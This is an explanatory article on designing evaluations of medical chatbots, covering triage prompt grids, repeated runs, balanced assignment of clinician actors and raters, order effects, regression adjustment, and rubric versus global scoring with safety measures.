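The ChatGPT Health test shows what pasted prompts do well. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote each of their 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They then varied four features of each of the 60 resulting vignettes:

- The patient was Black or white.
- The patient was a man or a woman.
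- The message did or did not include a misleading remark, such as a friend's opinion that it was nothing serious.
- The message did or did not mention an obstacle to care, such as a lack of transport.

Two options for each of four features make 16 combinations, and 60 vignettes in 16 conditions make 960 responses.

Because every vignette appeared in every combination, the researchers could measure the effect of one feature at a time. In the ambiguous cases, misleading remarks raised the share of responses with a changed triage level from 3.3% to 13.3%. Race, sex and obstacles to care had no significant effect, though the data were too sparse to rule out differences that would matter to patients.

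The two versions of a scenario could also produce very different behaviour. In one scenario, a 27-year-old patient had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health displayed a crisis-line banner in all 16 conditions when the message gave only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when it also listed normal test results. A researcher who tested only one version would have misjudged how reliably the banner appeared.

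However, a grid like this adds responses without adding diseases. All 64 responses behind the 52% come from two diseases, asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. When the researchers added four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, ChatGPT Health under-triaged them in none of the 128 responses. The 52% therefore describes two difficult cases well, but not emergencies in general.

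The required answer format also affected the result. ChatGPT Health was told to choose one letter from A to D, even if it would normally ask questions. According to the medical news site Pulse, OpenAI objected that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the same four emergency vignettes to six other models. The models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original prompt, 50% when the researchers reworded the messages as a patient might and let the models answer in prose, and 21% when the models had to answer the same reworded messages with a letter. Many of the prose answers told the patient to be seen that day and to go to the emergency department if a home test result was bad. Two language models acting as judges scored this as "within 24–48 hours". The models may have advised differently in prose, or the judges may have oversimplified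 their advice, and the experiment can't separate the two. Leah's script therefore has the actor ask where to go and how soon.

### The same grid with live patients

Pasting 960 prompts takes a small team a few days. Acting them out would take 320 hours at 20 minutes per conversation, the limit in the typed AMIE study. If scoring each conversation takes another 10 minutes, the total is 480 hours, or 12 forty-hour weeks for one clinician. Split among ten residents, that is 48 hours each.

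That covers one chatbot. Four arms would need 1,920 hours from the actors, and if one arm were human doctors, the doctors would spend another 320 hours in the consultations.

Few studies would have enough clinician time for this, so it makes sense to use pasted prompts to look for effects of wording and live conversations to test history-taking. A study could then repeat in live conversations only the feature that had the largest effect in the pasted prompts. For example, playing 20 cases with and without a friend's misleading remark takes 40 conversations, or 20 hours per chatbot at 30 minutes each.

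### Running the same prompt again

Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same message can produce different advice. In *Large language model triaging of simulated nephrology patient inbox messages*, researchers gave ChatGPT the same 150 simulated messages twice. It sorted 140 correctly each time, but it recognised 46 of the 50 emergencies the first time and 49 the second, while the number of non-urgent messages it sorted correctly fell from 49 to 46.

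Ramaswamy and colleagues ran each of their 960 prompts once. In the ketoacidosis case with laboratory results, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of eight prompts about white patients and four of eight about Black patients. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 28% of the time. Running those 16 prompts several times each would have shown whether the gap persisted.

Repeated runs also catch occasional failures. Suppose a chatbot gives Leah dangerous advice in one conversation out of five. One run has an 80% chance of missing the problem, five runs 33% and ten runs 11%. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran an asthma prompt 25 times and required GPT-5.2 to answer with a letter, it chose the right one four times, so a study with one run could have reported either a pass or a failure.

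Repeating a case with live actors takes as much time as running a new one and provides no information about any other disease. A small study might therefore repeat only its most dangerous cases and use its remaining hours for new ones.

### Keeping test cases away from the developers

If developers can see the test cases, they can adjust the system until it passes them, perhaps without meaning to. The score then reflects how well they prepared for those 20 patients and may be a poor guide to how the system would do with others. Baker and colleagues avoided this at first by using separate cases to set both the probability at which Babylon's checker would list a disease and the harm it assigned to each outcome.

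The researchers later made an exception after two of the three judges gave the checker's lists of diagnoses low marks, so they switched it to a setting that produced shorter lists and repeated the experiment. Those two judges then gave much higher marks. This suggests that they preferred short lists, but only tests on new cases could show how well the changed checker performs.

Ramaswamy and colleagues released all their prompts, which allowed Fraile Navarro and colleagues to check the work. But future models may learn from those prompts in training, which would make the prompts less useful for later studies. Researchers can publish some cases and hold back the rest for the next test.

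### Piloting the cases and checking the actors

Shah and colleagues acted out their cases before the study began. They removed unintended clues, evened out the difficulty and made sure that a reasonable interview could uncover the essential findings. A pilot of Leah's case might show that actors tend to mention the shivering when they describe her bad nights. Human doctors should play the doctor in these pilots, because if researchers adjust a case while watching the chatbot under test, the case is no longer new to them or fair to competing chatbots.

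The actors in the SBI study had 50 hours of training, and the researchers monitored them to keep their fidelity to the role at 90% or higher. The rating covered facts, tone of voice, emotion and signs of pain. An average like this is not strict enough for disclosure rules. An actor who handles 18 of Leah's 20 facts correctly scores 90%, but if one of the two mistakes is volunteering the fever, the encounter no longer tests whether the chatbot would ask about it. A checker should therefore go through the hidden facts one by one and note whether the chatbot asked about each and whether the actor revealed it.

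Baig, Beran and colleagues (2014), in *Accuracy of portrayal by standardized patients*, had two physicians compare recordings of actors in a medical examination with a checklist for each case, and a third settled disagreements. In the AI co-clinician study, five members of the team first watched eight recordings, and the clinicians among them then watched the rest, partly to see how well the residents had followed their instructions. Tiredness is also worth monitoring, since *Reliability in Healthcare Simulation Setting* describes a study in which emotionally demanding roles tired the actors and made their performances less consistent.

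Researchers should decide in advance which mistakes make an encounter invalid, and the person who applies the rule should not know the score. Otherwise, that person may be tempted to excuse a mistake when the chatbot did well and repeat the encounter when it did badly. The *Reporting guideline for chatbot health advice studies* (CHART) calls for details of the prompts and how researchers gave them to the chatbot. A study with actors should also report the disclosure rules and the number of encounters the researchers threw out.

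## Which clinician should take which case and which chatbot?

Even if every clinician follows the script, the way conversations are divided among them can make one chatbot look better than another. Suppose chatbots A and B both deserve 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, but one clinician scores every conversation 0.5 too high and another 0.5 too low. The lenient clinician takes 8 of the 10 conversations with A and 2 of the 10 with B, and the strict clinician takes the rest. A then receives eight scores of 4.0 and two of 3.0, an average of 3.8. B receives the reverse, an average of 3.2.

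The gap of 0.6 comes entirely from the uneven assignment of clinicians to chatbots, and a larger study would not shrink it. If the lenient clinician took 800 of 1,000 conversations with A and 200 of 1,000 with B, the averages would still be 3.8 and 3.2.

If each clinician takes five conversations with each chatbot, both chatbots average 3.5. The clinicians' workloads can differ, as long as each clinician has the same share of every arm. If the lenient one took 8 of the 10 conversations with each chatbot, both would average 3.8, which is too high, but the scores would still be equal. A plan that keeps these shares the same and also gives the clinicians a comparable mix of cases is a *balanced assignment*. It protects the comparison from differences in *severity*, a rater's tendency to score lower than other raters do for the same performance.

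### How much raters differ

Medical examiners call their strict colleagues hawks and their lenient ones doves. McManus, Thompson and Mollon (2006), in *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, describe "Examiner X", who examined 367 candidates for membership of the UK's colleges of physicians. Of these candidates, 46.3% passed, compared with 66.0% of the other candidates.

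A low pass rate could also mean that an examiner happened to get weak candidates. In the version of the examination that the colleges introduced in 2001, two examiners watch the same encounter and mark it without conferring, so any difference between their marks must come from the examiners. McManus and colleagues analysed 142,030 of these marks. Examiners accounted for 12% of the variation due to candidates, stations and examiners. Correcting the marks for examiners' severity would have changed the result for about 4% of candidates.

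*Pass/fail decisions and standards* (Homer, 2022) found a larger effect in 442 sittings of an exam for foreign-trained doctors who want to work in Britain's National Health Service. Examiners accounted for 15.9% of the variation in station scores and candidates for 11.4%, so a score at one station depended more on who marked it than on the candidate's overall ability. About two thirds of the variation was unexplained. Leaving that out, as McManus and colleagues did, would raise the examiners' share to about 47%. *Inter-rater reliability in clinical assessments* cites a similar result from a 2008 test of communication skills, in which examiners accounted for 44% of the variation and students for 10.3%.

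Examiner severity in Homer's study had a standard deviation of 0.96 points on a 12-point scale. If severity follows a bell curve, two examiners picked at random would differ by about 1.1 points on average, or 9% of the scale. In the AI co-clinician study, physicians scored higher than Google's system on the list of diagnoses by about 11% of the scale. A schedule that assigned more of the severe raters to one side could produce or hide much of a gap that size.

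Medical schools deal with this problem partly by using many examiners. A candidate in the examination that Homer studied meets 18 of them, so differences in strictness partly average out. A chatbot study with six or ten raters benefits less from averaging and depends more on which rater takes which case and chatbot.

### Full crossing

The simplest balanced plan is *full crossing*, in which every clinician plays every case with every chatbot. Here it is for three clinicians, three cases and two chatbots.

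| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician 1 | A, B | A, B | A, B |
| Clinician 2 | A, B | A, B | A, B |
| Clinician 3 | A, B | A, B | A, B |

If every clinician tests every chatbot on every case, how strictly a clinician rates can't favour one chatbot over another, and every case has the same raters. Gwet (2018) points out that many measures of agreement assume this design, even though raters often see only some of the cases.

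The drawback is the amount of work. This table contains 18 encounters, but six clinicians each playing 30 cases with two chatbots would need 360. At 30 minutes each, including scoring, that is 180 hours. Each clinician would also play all 30 patients twice and could get bored.

### Latin squares

A *Latin square* is a grid in which every symbol appears once in each row and once in each column. With three clinicians, three cases and three chatbots, a Latin square needs 9 encounters instead of the 27 needed to test every combination.

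| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician 1 | A | B | C |
| Clinician 2 | B | C | A |
| Clinician 3 | C | A | B |

Each chatbot is paired once with every clinician and once with every case, so a strict clinician or a hard case affects all three chatbots equally. But if clinician 3 plays case 2 badly, only chatbot A's score is affected, and researchers can't tell from the scores whether the chatbot or the acting was at fault. They therefore need several squares, with different clinicians or cases in each, so that such accidents tend to cancel out.

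The study of *DiagLink*, the system that assists both doctor and patient, used four squares. Each was a separate round with three physicians, three simulated patients and three versions of the software. Each simulated patient played one case three times, once with each version and each time with a different physician. The four rounds produced 36 consultations, and no physician saw the same case twice. Avoiding repeats is essential when a human doctor makes the diagnosis, because the doctor would recognise the case. Researchers can give a chatbot the same case again if they open a new session without saved memory.

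Because each simulated patient played only one case, low ratings from one of them could mean a hard case or a strict rater. This doesn't affect the comparison between the three versions of the software, since each patient tried all of them. But nobody took part in more than one round, so we can't tell from the scores whether the raters in one round were stricter than those in another.

### Balanced incomplete blocks

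In a *balanced incomplete block design*, each case goes to only some of the clinicians, but every pair of clinicians shares the same number of cases. The table shows a plan in which each clinician skips one case and plays the others with both chatbots.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician 1 | A, B | A, B | A, B | – |
| Clinician 2 | A, B | A, B | – | A, B |
| Clinician 3 | A, B | – | A, B | A, B |
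| Clinician 4 | – | A, B | A, B | A, B |

Clinicians 1 and 2 share cases 1 and 2, clinicians 3 and 4 share cases 3 and 4, and every other pair also shares exactly two. Five letters describe such a plan:

- *v* is the number of clinicians.
- *b* is the number of cases.
- *k* is the number of clinicians who play each case.
- *r* is the number of cases each clinician plays.
- *λ* (lambda) is the number of cases that any two clinicians share.

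The numbers have to satisfy two conditions:

*bk = vr*

*λ(v − 1) = r(k − 1)*

Both sides of *bk = vr* count the total number of times a clinician takes on a case. There are *b* cases with *k* clinicians each, and *v* clinicians with *r* cases each. In the table, both sides equal 12.

The other condition counts how often one clinician shares a case with a colleague. Clinician 1 has *r* = 3 cases and shares each with *k* − 1 = 2 others, which makes 3 × 2 = 6 pairings. These must be split equally among the *v* − 1 = 3 colleagues, so Clinician 1 shares *λ* = 2 cases with each.

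If *λ* is not a whole number, no balanced plan exists. For example, if ten clinicians share 20 cases, with two clinicians per case, each clinician plays four cases and so shares a case with a colleague only four times. Spread evenly over nine colleagues, that makes *λ* 4/9. With five clinicians, each plays eight cases and shares two with each of the four colleagues, so the plan is balanced, but the results then rest on five people's judgement instead of ten. A whole-number *λ* doesn't always guarantee that a balanced plan exists, but it does with two clinicians per case, because every possible pair can be listed *λ* times.

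A plan can give every clinician the same workload and still be unbalanced. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026), 60 physicians each diagnosed six written cases, and each case went to six physicians. This satisfies *bk = vr*, but balance would require *λ* to be 30/59, which is not a whole number. The physicians also chose cases that suited their specialties. That choice is reasonable in a study comparing software with doctors in their own fields, but it would be a mistake in one where clinicians play the patients and score the chatbots. If the heart specialists took all the heart cases and scored strictly, the researchers could not tell whether low scores reflected strict scoring or chatbots that were bad at heart disease.

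### Round-robin pairing

*Round-robin pairing* rotates the pairs of clinicians from one batch of cases to the next. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) used it with three physicians who read transcripts and did not play patients. The transcripts came from a Google research chatbot, also called SymptomAI, that interviewed Fitbit users about their own symptoms. The researchers divided 517 of these conversations into three equal batches.

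| Batch | Write their own lists of diagnoses | Ranks all the lists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clinicians 1 and 2 | Clinician 3 |
| 2 | Clinicians 2 and 3 | Clinician 1 |
| 3 | Clinicians 3 and 1 | Clinician 2 |

Each clinician wrote lists for two thirds of the conversations and judged the remaining third, so nobody ranked their own work. For each conversation, the judge saw three lists in the same format and in random order, two from colleagues and one from SymptomAI. Judges ranked SymptomAI's list first in more than half of the conversations, compared with the third expected by chance.

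Ranking also removes the effect of a physician's severity, because even a harsh rater has to put one list first, but it does not remove a preference for certain kinds of list. If all three physicians liked the kind of list that SymptomAI produces, rotating them would not change the result.

The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of clinicians. Ten clinicians form 45 pairs, more than a small study can cover. A ring needs only ten shared cases, with clinician 1 sharing a case with clinician 2, clinician 2 with clinician 3, and so on, until clinician 10 shares one with clinician 1. McManus and colleagues explain why such links are enough by comparing them to the ranking of chess players, many of whom have never played each other. If clinician 1 scores 0.3 lower than clinician 2, and clinician 2 scores 0.2 lower than clinician 3, then clinician 1 probably scores about 0.5 lower than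 clinician 3. The estimate gets less certain with each additional link. If clinicians 1 to 5 shared cases only with one another, and clinicians 6 to 10 did the same, nothing would link the two groups.

### A plan for six clinicians and 30 cases

Six clinicians form 15 pairs, so with 30 cases, each pair can be assigned two. In the notation above, *v* = 6, *b* = 30, *k* = 2, *r* = 10 and *λ* = 2. Both conditions hold, since 30 × 2 = 6 × 10 and 2 × 5 = 10 × 1.

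A sports league in which every team plays every other team twice has the same structure, so researchers can borrow its fixture list.

| Pairs | Cases, first half | Cases, second half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 & 6, 2 & 5, 3 & 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 16, 17, 18 |
| 2 & 6, 3 & 1, 4 & 5 | 4, 5, 6 | 19, 20, 21 |
| 3 & 6, 4 & 2, 5 & 1 | 7, 8, 9 | 22, 23, 24 |
| 4 & 6, 5 & 3, 1 & 2 | 10, 11, 12 | 25, 26, 27 |
| 5 & 6, 1 & 4, 2 & 3 | 13, 14, 15 | 28, 29, 30 |

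Clinicians 1 and 6 take case 1, clinicians 2 and 5 take case 2, and so on. Both members of a pair play their case with both chatbots, in opposite orders. In the first half of the cases, the clinician named first in the pair starts with chatbot A and the other starts with B. In the second half, they swap starting chatbots. For example, clinician 1 plays case 1 with A and then B, and case 16 with B and then A. Overall, each clinician starts with A five times and with B five times.

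The total is 30 cases × 2 clinicians × 2 chatbots = 120 encounters, or 60 hours of work. Each clinician spends ten hours on 20 encounters, ten with each chatbot. Full crossing would take three times as long and provide six opinions on every case instead of two, but it would be no better at keeping differences in how harshly clinicians rate from biasing the comparison between chatbots.

The fixture list also makes the mix of cases easy to balance. Each of the ten rounds has three cases, and every clinician plays exactly one of them. If all three cases in a round are equally urgent, the researchers can use three rounds for home care, four for a doctor's visit within days and three for emergencies, and every clinician will get the same mix. The researchers should draw lots to decide who is clinician 1 and which case of the right urgency goes in each slot, so that nobody can steer a chosen case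 to a lenient colleague.

If one clinician drops out before starting, the study loses 20 encounters, ten with each chatbot. Each pair of the remaining five clinicians still shares two cases, but ten cases have one actor instead of two. Losing a clinician halfway through a case does more damage, because that clinician has then scored only one of the two chatbots on that case.

### Which chatbot goes first

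The plan reverses the order because raters' standards can drift. Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2022), in *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, added videos of student performances to a real examination. Some examiners saw a given video early in their session and others saw it late. On a scale from 6 to 27, examiners gave the videos an average of 19.9 points early in the session and 18.6 late. The videos were identical, so the examiners must have become stricter.

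Earlier studies of live examinations disagree about whether scores rise or fall over the day. One found that they rose by 0.88% per station, and another found that they fell by 0.14%. Researchers therefore can't correct for tiredness by subtracting a standard amount, so they need to give each chatbot an equal share of early and late slots in the schedule.

Raters can also show a *contrast effect*, judging a performance worse after a good one and better after a bad one. Yeates and colleagues found none in this examination, but they review three earlier experiments that found a moderate one. They suggest that the detailed marking instructions may have protected their examiners. A chatbot study could be more vulnerable, because its arms may differ greatly in quality. In the AI co-clinician study, a resident might have gone straight from a physician to the stripped-down Talker, which scored less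 than a third as many points.

Clinicians playing a patient also learn from repetition. In the second conversation as Leah, the restaurant cook with a spinal infection, a clinician knows which questions to expect and may mention the fever before being asked, because it came up last time.

Opposite orders cancel any change that affects both chatbots equally. If second conversations score 0.3 lower, each chatbot's average drops by 0.15, because half of its conversations come second. An effect that runs only one way does not cancel. Suppose A is so thorough that B scores 0.4 lower when it follows A, while A scores the same in either position. B's average then drops by 0.2 because of the order alone. The researchers can check for this by comparing the chatbots on only the first conversation that each clinician had about each case. The six-clinician plan has 60 of those, 30 with each chatbot.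 The researchers can also leave a week or more between the two conversations.

Four arms can be ordered in 24 ways, but four well-chosen orders are enough. If the arms are A, B, C and D, the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB put each arm in every position once. Each arm also immediately follows every other arm exactly once, which spreads out any contrast effects.

### How the AI co-clinician study assigned its residents

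Shah and colleagues assigned residents complete sets of four encounters, one per arm. The 20 cases and ten repeats made 30 sets, an average of three per resident. Each resident contributed the same number of encounters to every arm, so differences in how severely residents rated could not favour any arm.

The researchers put the arms in random order, which is fair on average but can be uneven in a small study. If they drew a fresh order for each of 30 sets, each arm would go first 7.5 times on average, but anything from 3 to 12 times would not be unusual. Using the four balanced orders in turn would have made each arm go first 7 or 8 times.

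The plan is weaker for the ten cases that only one resident played. If all four arms scored badly on one of these, the case may have been hard, or the resident may have acted it poorly. The arms can still be compared, but a claim that a system struggles with that disease is less secure. The ten repeated cases also show how far two residents agreed, though ten cases are limited evidence.

The residents never saw the human doctor's face, because the AI systems had none. This kept the doctor's appearance from affecting the scores, but the residents still knew when they were talking to a physician.

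Balancing the assignments can't correct raters' prejudice for or against one arm. If all ten residents gave fellow doctors 5 percentage points extra out of loyalty, the physician arm's score would rise by 5 points. Every resident would show the same pattern, so no one could detect the prejudice from the scores.

Actors may easily tell two unnamed chatbots apart after a few cases if one always apologises and the other always summarises. Researchers can use new code names for each encounter and ask the actor afterwards which system it was. With two chatbots, the blinding has probably worked if actors guess right about half the time. Readers should know if actors guess right 90% of the time before they trust a small difference in empathy ratings.

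### Adjusting the scores with a regression

*Regression* is a way of estimating how much each of several factors contributes to a score. Shah and colleagues fitted a model with terms for arm, case and clinician:

*score = μ + arm + case + clinician + error*

*μ* (mu) is a baseline score. The arm, case and clinician terms are the amounts to add or subtract for the chatbot, the patient script and the clinician playing the patient, and the error is whatever remains. Suppose the baseline is 3.5, the chatbot adds 0.2, a hard case subtracts 0.6 and a strict clinician subtracts 0.4. The model predicts a score of 2.7. If the clinician actually gives 3.0, the error is +0.3. The computer chooses the amounts that minimize the sum of the squared errors.

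In the example at the start of this section, the model would compare chatbots A and B within each clinician's scores. The lenient clinician gave both chatbots 4.0 and the strict one gave both 3.0, so the model would correctly estimate no difference between them.

Regression can correct for a lopsided schedule, but the result is less precise than one from a balanced schedule. The lenient clinician had eight conversations with A and two with B, and the strict clinician had the reverse. With ordinary random variation in the scores, about 31 conversations on this schedule would give the same precision as 20 on a balanced one. If the lenient clinician had taken every conversation with A and the strict one every conversation with B, no calculation could separate the difference between the chatbots from the difference between the clinicians.

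Adjusting for examiner severity can add error to scores. *Investigating the accuracy of adjusting for examiner differences* (Yeates and McCray, 2024) simulated examinations with known true scores, in which different groups of examiners marked different students. It estimated severity from videos that several groups had scored, then corrected the students' scores. When one school's examiners were much stricter than the other's, the correction reduced the error in students' scores by up to 71%. When the schools were equally strict, it barely helped, and under some conditions it made the scores less accurate. This can happen because the severity estimate has random error, which the correction adds to the score.

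In a balanced study with no missing encounters, the regression doesn't change the differences between the arms' averages, so the physicians' lead of 16.5 points over AI co-clinician would stay the same. But the regression gives a better estimate of the uncertainty, because it no longer counts the effects of hard cases and strict residents as random noise.

### What the regression cannot fix

The regression uses a single adjustment for each clinician and applies it equally to every chatbot. A clinician who favours one chatbot breaks that assumption. Suppose five of six clinicians score A and B equally, and the sixth always gives B 1.5 points less than A. B's average falls by 0.25, which appears in the regression results as a real difference between the chatbots.

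Researchers can look for such clinicians by calculating each clinician's gap between A and B. Homer could not check for comparable quirks because examiners rarely marked the same station twice. In the six-clinician plan, each gap is based on ten cases played with both chatbots, which is enough to reveal a large preference but not the reason for it. The sixth clinician may dislike B, or may act in a way that B handles badly, such as giving very short answers.

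The clinician term also combines how each clinician plays the patient with how they score the chatbot. Balanced assignment keeps both from biasing the comparison between chatbots, but separating them requires someone else to score the same recordings.

The model that Shah and colleagues describe also has no term for practice, such as whether an encounter was the resident's first or fourth time through the case. Other researchers could add one to correct for a general improvement or decline, but it would not correct for what a resident learned from one particular chatbot.

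The number of actors also limits how far the results generalize. The clinician terms in the model describe only the ten residents who took part, all in internal medicine at two academic hospitals. They can't show whether residents elsewhere would have preferred a different system. Giving the same ten residents more cases would make the estimates more precise only for them.

This problem is worse in the human arm, because three physicians handled all 30 of its encounters. Doctors' scores varied widely in the Babylon study. If physicians' average scores on a video consultation had a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of three randomly chosen physicians would have a standard deviation of 5.8 points. The human arm could then score 11 points above or below the average for all physicians by chance.

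The choice of physicians, which contributes a standard deviation of 5.8 points, probably couldn't explain a lead of 16.5 points, but it might explain the physicians' lead of about 8 points on the treatment plan. Spreading the same 30 encounters across 15 physicians, two each, would reduce that standard deviation to 2.6 points.

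## Who should score the conversation, and on what scale?

Having another clinician score the recordings later can help separate the acting from the scoring. But that clinician misses some of what the actor experienced, so the two are suited to answering different questions.

### The actor or a later reader

The residents in the AI co-clinician study scored each call with the system's voice, instructions and pauses fresh in their minds. A transcript would not show the length of the pauses, which can differ greatly between systems. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* reports that, in simulated consultations, the design behind AI co-clinician took an average of 21.4 seconds to reply, compared with 2.6 seconds for the newer video version of AMIE.

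But an actor has a lot to keep track of. A resident playing Chris has to stay vague about the pain, simulate arm weakness at the right moment and notice whether the system asked about both chest pain and past heart disease. Someone reading the conversation afterwards can go back and look for the question. Shah and colleagues wrote scoring items that a rater could check against the recording, so another clinician could have scored them too.

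The actor also knows the diagnosis from the start, and may give a chatbot too much credit for mentioning it in passing. A reader could avoid this by writing down a diagnosis and triage advice before seeing the answer key. In both the text and video studies of AMIE, however, the readers had the full case file while scoring, so they had the same hindsight.

A polished manner can sway either kind of rater. Shah and colleagues noticed in their recordings that AI co-clinician stayed articulate and professional even when it left out important questions about a disease, while the human doctors' fluency rose and fell with their confidence about the condition. Clinicians used to judging colleagues may take fluency as a sign of knowledge, which is a poor guide when a system is equally fluent about everything. Tu and colleagues raise a similar possibility about empathy, because AMIE's typed replies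 were longer and better structured than the doctors' and may have looked as if more time had gone into them.

Actors and reviewers can also rate the same conversations differently. In the video study of AMIE, physicians who watched the recordings gave AMIE 82% for empathy and the human doctors 71%. The actors' ratings showed no significant difference on empathy and leaned towards the doctors on rapport and partnership, although that lean could be due to chance. A researcher who wants to know whether patients would feel at ease should probably give more weight to the actors' ratings, because the actors took part in the conversations.

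### How the AMIE studies divide the scoring

Tu and colleagues left the medical scoring to specialists, although their actors included medical students, residents and nurse practitioners, who could have judged parts of it. Three specialists from the relevant field and region scored each case, so a Canadian lung case went to three Canadian lung specialists. They scored both AMIE and the human doctor, in random order and without knowing which was which. Across 159 cases, that makes 954 readings.

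The researchers used the median of the three scores for quality and a majority vote on whether a diagnosis was correct. If the specialists give 4, 4 and 1, the median is 4 and the average is 3, so using the median keeps one eccentric rater from lowering the score. But if the third specialist gave a 1 after spotting a dangerous drug combination that the others had missed, using the median would hide that warning too. For safety questions, it makes more sense to have someone investigate whenever even one rater reports a serious danger.

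The specialists rated AMIE significantly higher than the doctors on 30 of 32 questions. The two exceptions were both about safety, asking whether the advice to escalate care was appropriate and whether the consultation was free of invented information.

*Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025) tested a later version of AMIE on 100 cases, each with three visits. Actors and specialists both rated seven aspects of managing an illness, such as shared decision-making. Only specialists rated the other three: choosing between reasonable treatments, knowledge of the illness, and predicting its course. This division is sensible because a patient can feel well informed by a prediction that is wrong.

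The video study, published in August 2026, used 20 primary care physicians as readers. They had the recording, the transcript and a questionnaire in which AMIE or the human doctor had recorded their diagnoses and plans after the call. One physician scored all three arms of each case, so the 100 cases took 300readings, compared with 900 if three physicians had scored each case. However, if that physician overlooked a mistake, there was no second reader to catch it.

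### Two kinds of scale

A *global scale* applies the same general rating criteria to every case. A *case-specific rubric* is written for one case and describes what earns each score. The AI co-clinician study used both, and the table shows how each dealt with treatment in Chris's case.

| | Global scale | Case-specific rubric |
|---|---|---|
| What the resident scores | Whether the doctor chose a comprehensive, sensible and appropriate management plan | Whether the doctor recommended physical therapy and conservative care, with anti-inflammatory drugs, Tylenol or ice for pain |
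| Lowest score | 1: does not know the correct plan and chooses an inappropriate one | 0: gives no plan, or gives unsafe advice |
| In between | 2, 3 and 4: no description | 1: gives a generic or incomplete plan, such as "take medicine for pain" |
| Highest score | 5: chooses a comprehensive, sensible and appropriate plan | 2: gives treatment steps that are based on evidence and suit the case |

If the system tells Chris to take ibuprofen and rest, the plan is incomplete under the rubric and earns 1 point. On the global scale, one resident might give it a 4 because the advice is reasonable, while another might give it a 2 because it leaves out physical therapy. Two residents who played the same case tended to agree more closely on the rubrics than on impressions such as clarity.

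Global scales have advantages too. Shah and colleagues cite research on medical students in which global ratings were more consistent from case to case than checklists, and better at measuring the intended skill. Raters can also use them to reward a good approach that the case writer did not foresee. Under a rubric, a system may score well for asking every possible question, even if a real patient would have given up halfway.

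Rubrics also take more work to write. Shah and colleagues tested theirs with a trained actor, then removed items that were ambiguous or counted the same behaviour twice. Before the study, the raters scored the same encounters and resolved their disagreements. The video study of AMIE needed a new 20-point rubric for each of its 100 cases, with full, half or no credit for each criterion.

### The same consultations on both scales

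AI co-clinician looked closer to the physicians on the global scale than on the rubrics, even when the two forms covered similar ground.

| What the residents scored | Form | Physicians | AI co-clinician | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of diagnoses | Global scale | 84.2% | 73.3% | 10.8 |
| Clinical reasoning | Rubric | 90.0% | 75.0% | 15.0 |
| Management plan | Global scale | 90.0% | 81.7% | 8.3 |
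| Treatment steps | Rubric | 88.3% | 69.2% | 19.2 |
| Red flags | Rubric | 86.7% | 66.7% | 20.0 |

In the unstable angina case, for example, a chatbot that sends the patient to the emergency room without naming the tests the patient needs could get a good global rating but would lose points on a rubric that lists those tests.

The global scale also has no question about red flags. Of its 16 items, only the one on patient welfare mentions safety, and it combines safety with respect, comfort and dignity. A polite system that misses a vital question could still score fairly well. In the depression case, AI co-clinician did not adequately assess the patient's risk of self-harm. In the shingles case, it recognised the pattern of the rash but did not ask the questions needed to rule out infectious causes.

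Part of the difference between the forms' results comes from their scales. One step down is a drop of 25 percentage points on the global scale, which runs from 1 to 5, but 50 on the rubric, which runs from 0 to 2, so the same small fault can look bigger on the rubric. AI co-clinician didn't always do well on the global scale either, and scored badly there on how well it asked about past illnesses. The safest conclusion is that a good global rating for diagnosis or treatment doesn't show that a system asked about the dangers in a particular case.

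### How a high total can hide a dangerous mistake

A total score can rank the more dangerous of two chatbots first. For example, a rubric for a patient with depression might have 20 items worth 2 points each. One chatbot asks about mood, sleep, appetite and medicines, explains the diagnosis kindly and arranges a follow-up, but never asks about self-harm. It loses 2 of the 40 points and scores 95%. Another asks about self-harm and responds properly, but skips the family history and doesn't explain how long treatment takes. It loses 4 points and scores 90%.

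Real rubrics work in much the same way. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* includes the full rubric for a woman with an inflamed stomach, in which screening for red flags such as weight loss is worth 1 point out of 20. Shah and colleagues called some of their items "non-negotiable" because they were critical to safety, but each of those items was worth the same 2 points as any other.

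One solution is to let a critical mistake override the total. *GAPS* (2025), an automated test for medical AI, uses this formula:

*score = (points earned − penalties) ÷ points available*

The penalties depend on how serious each error is, from S1 for irrelevant material to S4 for a critical error. A single S4 error sets the whole score to zero. Under this rule, the chatbot that never asked about self-harm would drop from 95% to 0%.

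The override works for one case, but averaging over many cases dilutes its effect. If the chatbot scores zero on that case and 90% on each of 19 others, its average is 85.5%. A reader would think the chatbot was slightly mediocre and could not tell that it had failed to ask a depressed patient about self-harm.

An override also depends on someone noticing the mistake. *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (2025) discusses an AI system that checks patients' records before an anaesthetic and might overlook earlier treatment with bleomycin, a cancer drug that can make anaesthesia more dangerous. The researchers consider capping the score when the system misses a critical risk, but point out that the cap does nothing if the AI judge misses the risk too. A tired clinician could make the same mistake, so it is worth listing the critical facts on the scoring form in advance.

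Reporting safety alongside the total score is simpler. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) does this with 17 safety measures, such as recognising critical illness, and a separate set for effectiveness. Most safety measures allow partial credit, but a few are pass-or-fail because they cover treatments that a patient must never be given.

### Four safety measures

Four measures are enough for a study with clinician actors. The table applies them to the conversation in which the chatbot told Leah she had strained a muscle.

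| Measure | What the rater records | Leah's result |
|---|---|---|
| Missed red flags | Each listed red flag that the system did not ask about | Fever and injecting drugs |
| Under-triage | Advice less urgent than the lowest acceptable level | Yes: home care instead of the emergency department |
| Over-triage | Advice more urgent than the highest acceptable level | No |
| Severity of possible harm | The worst likely result if the patient follows the advice and nobody else steps in | Severe: paralysis |

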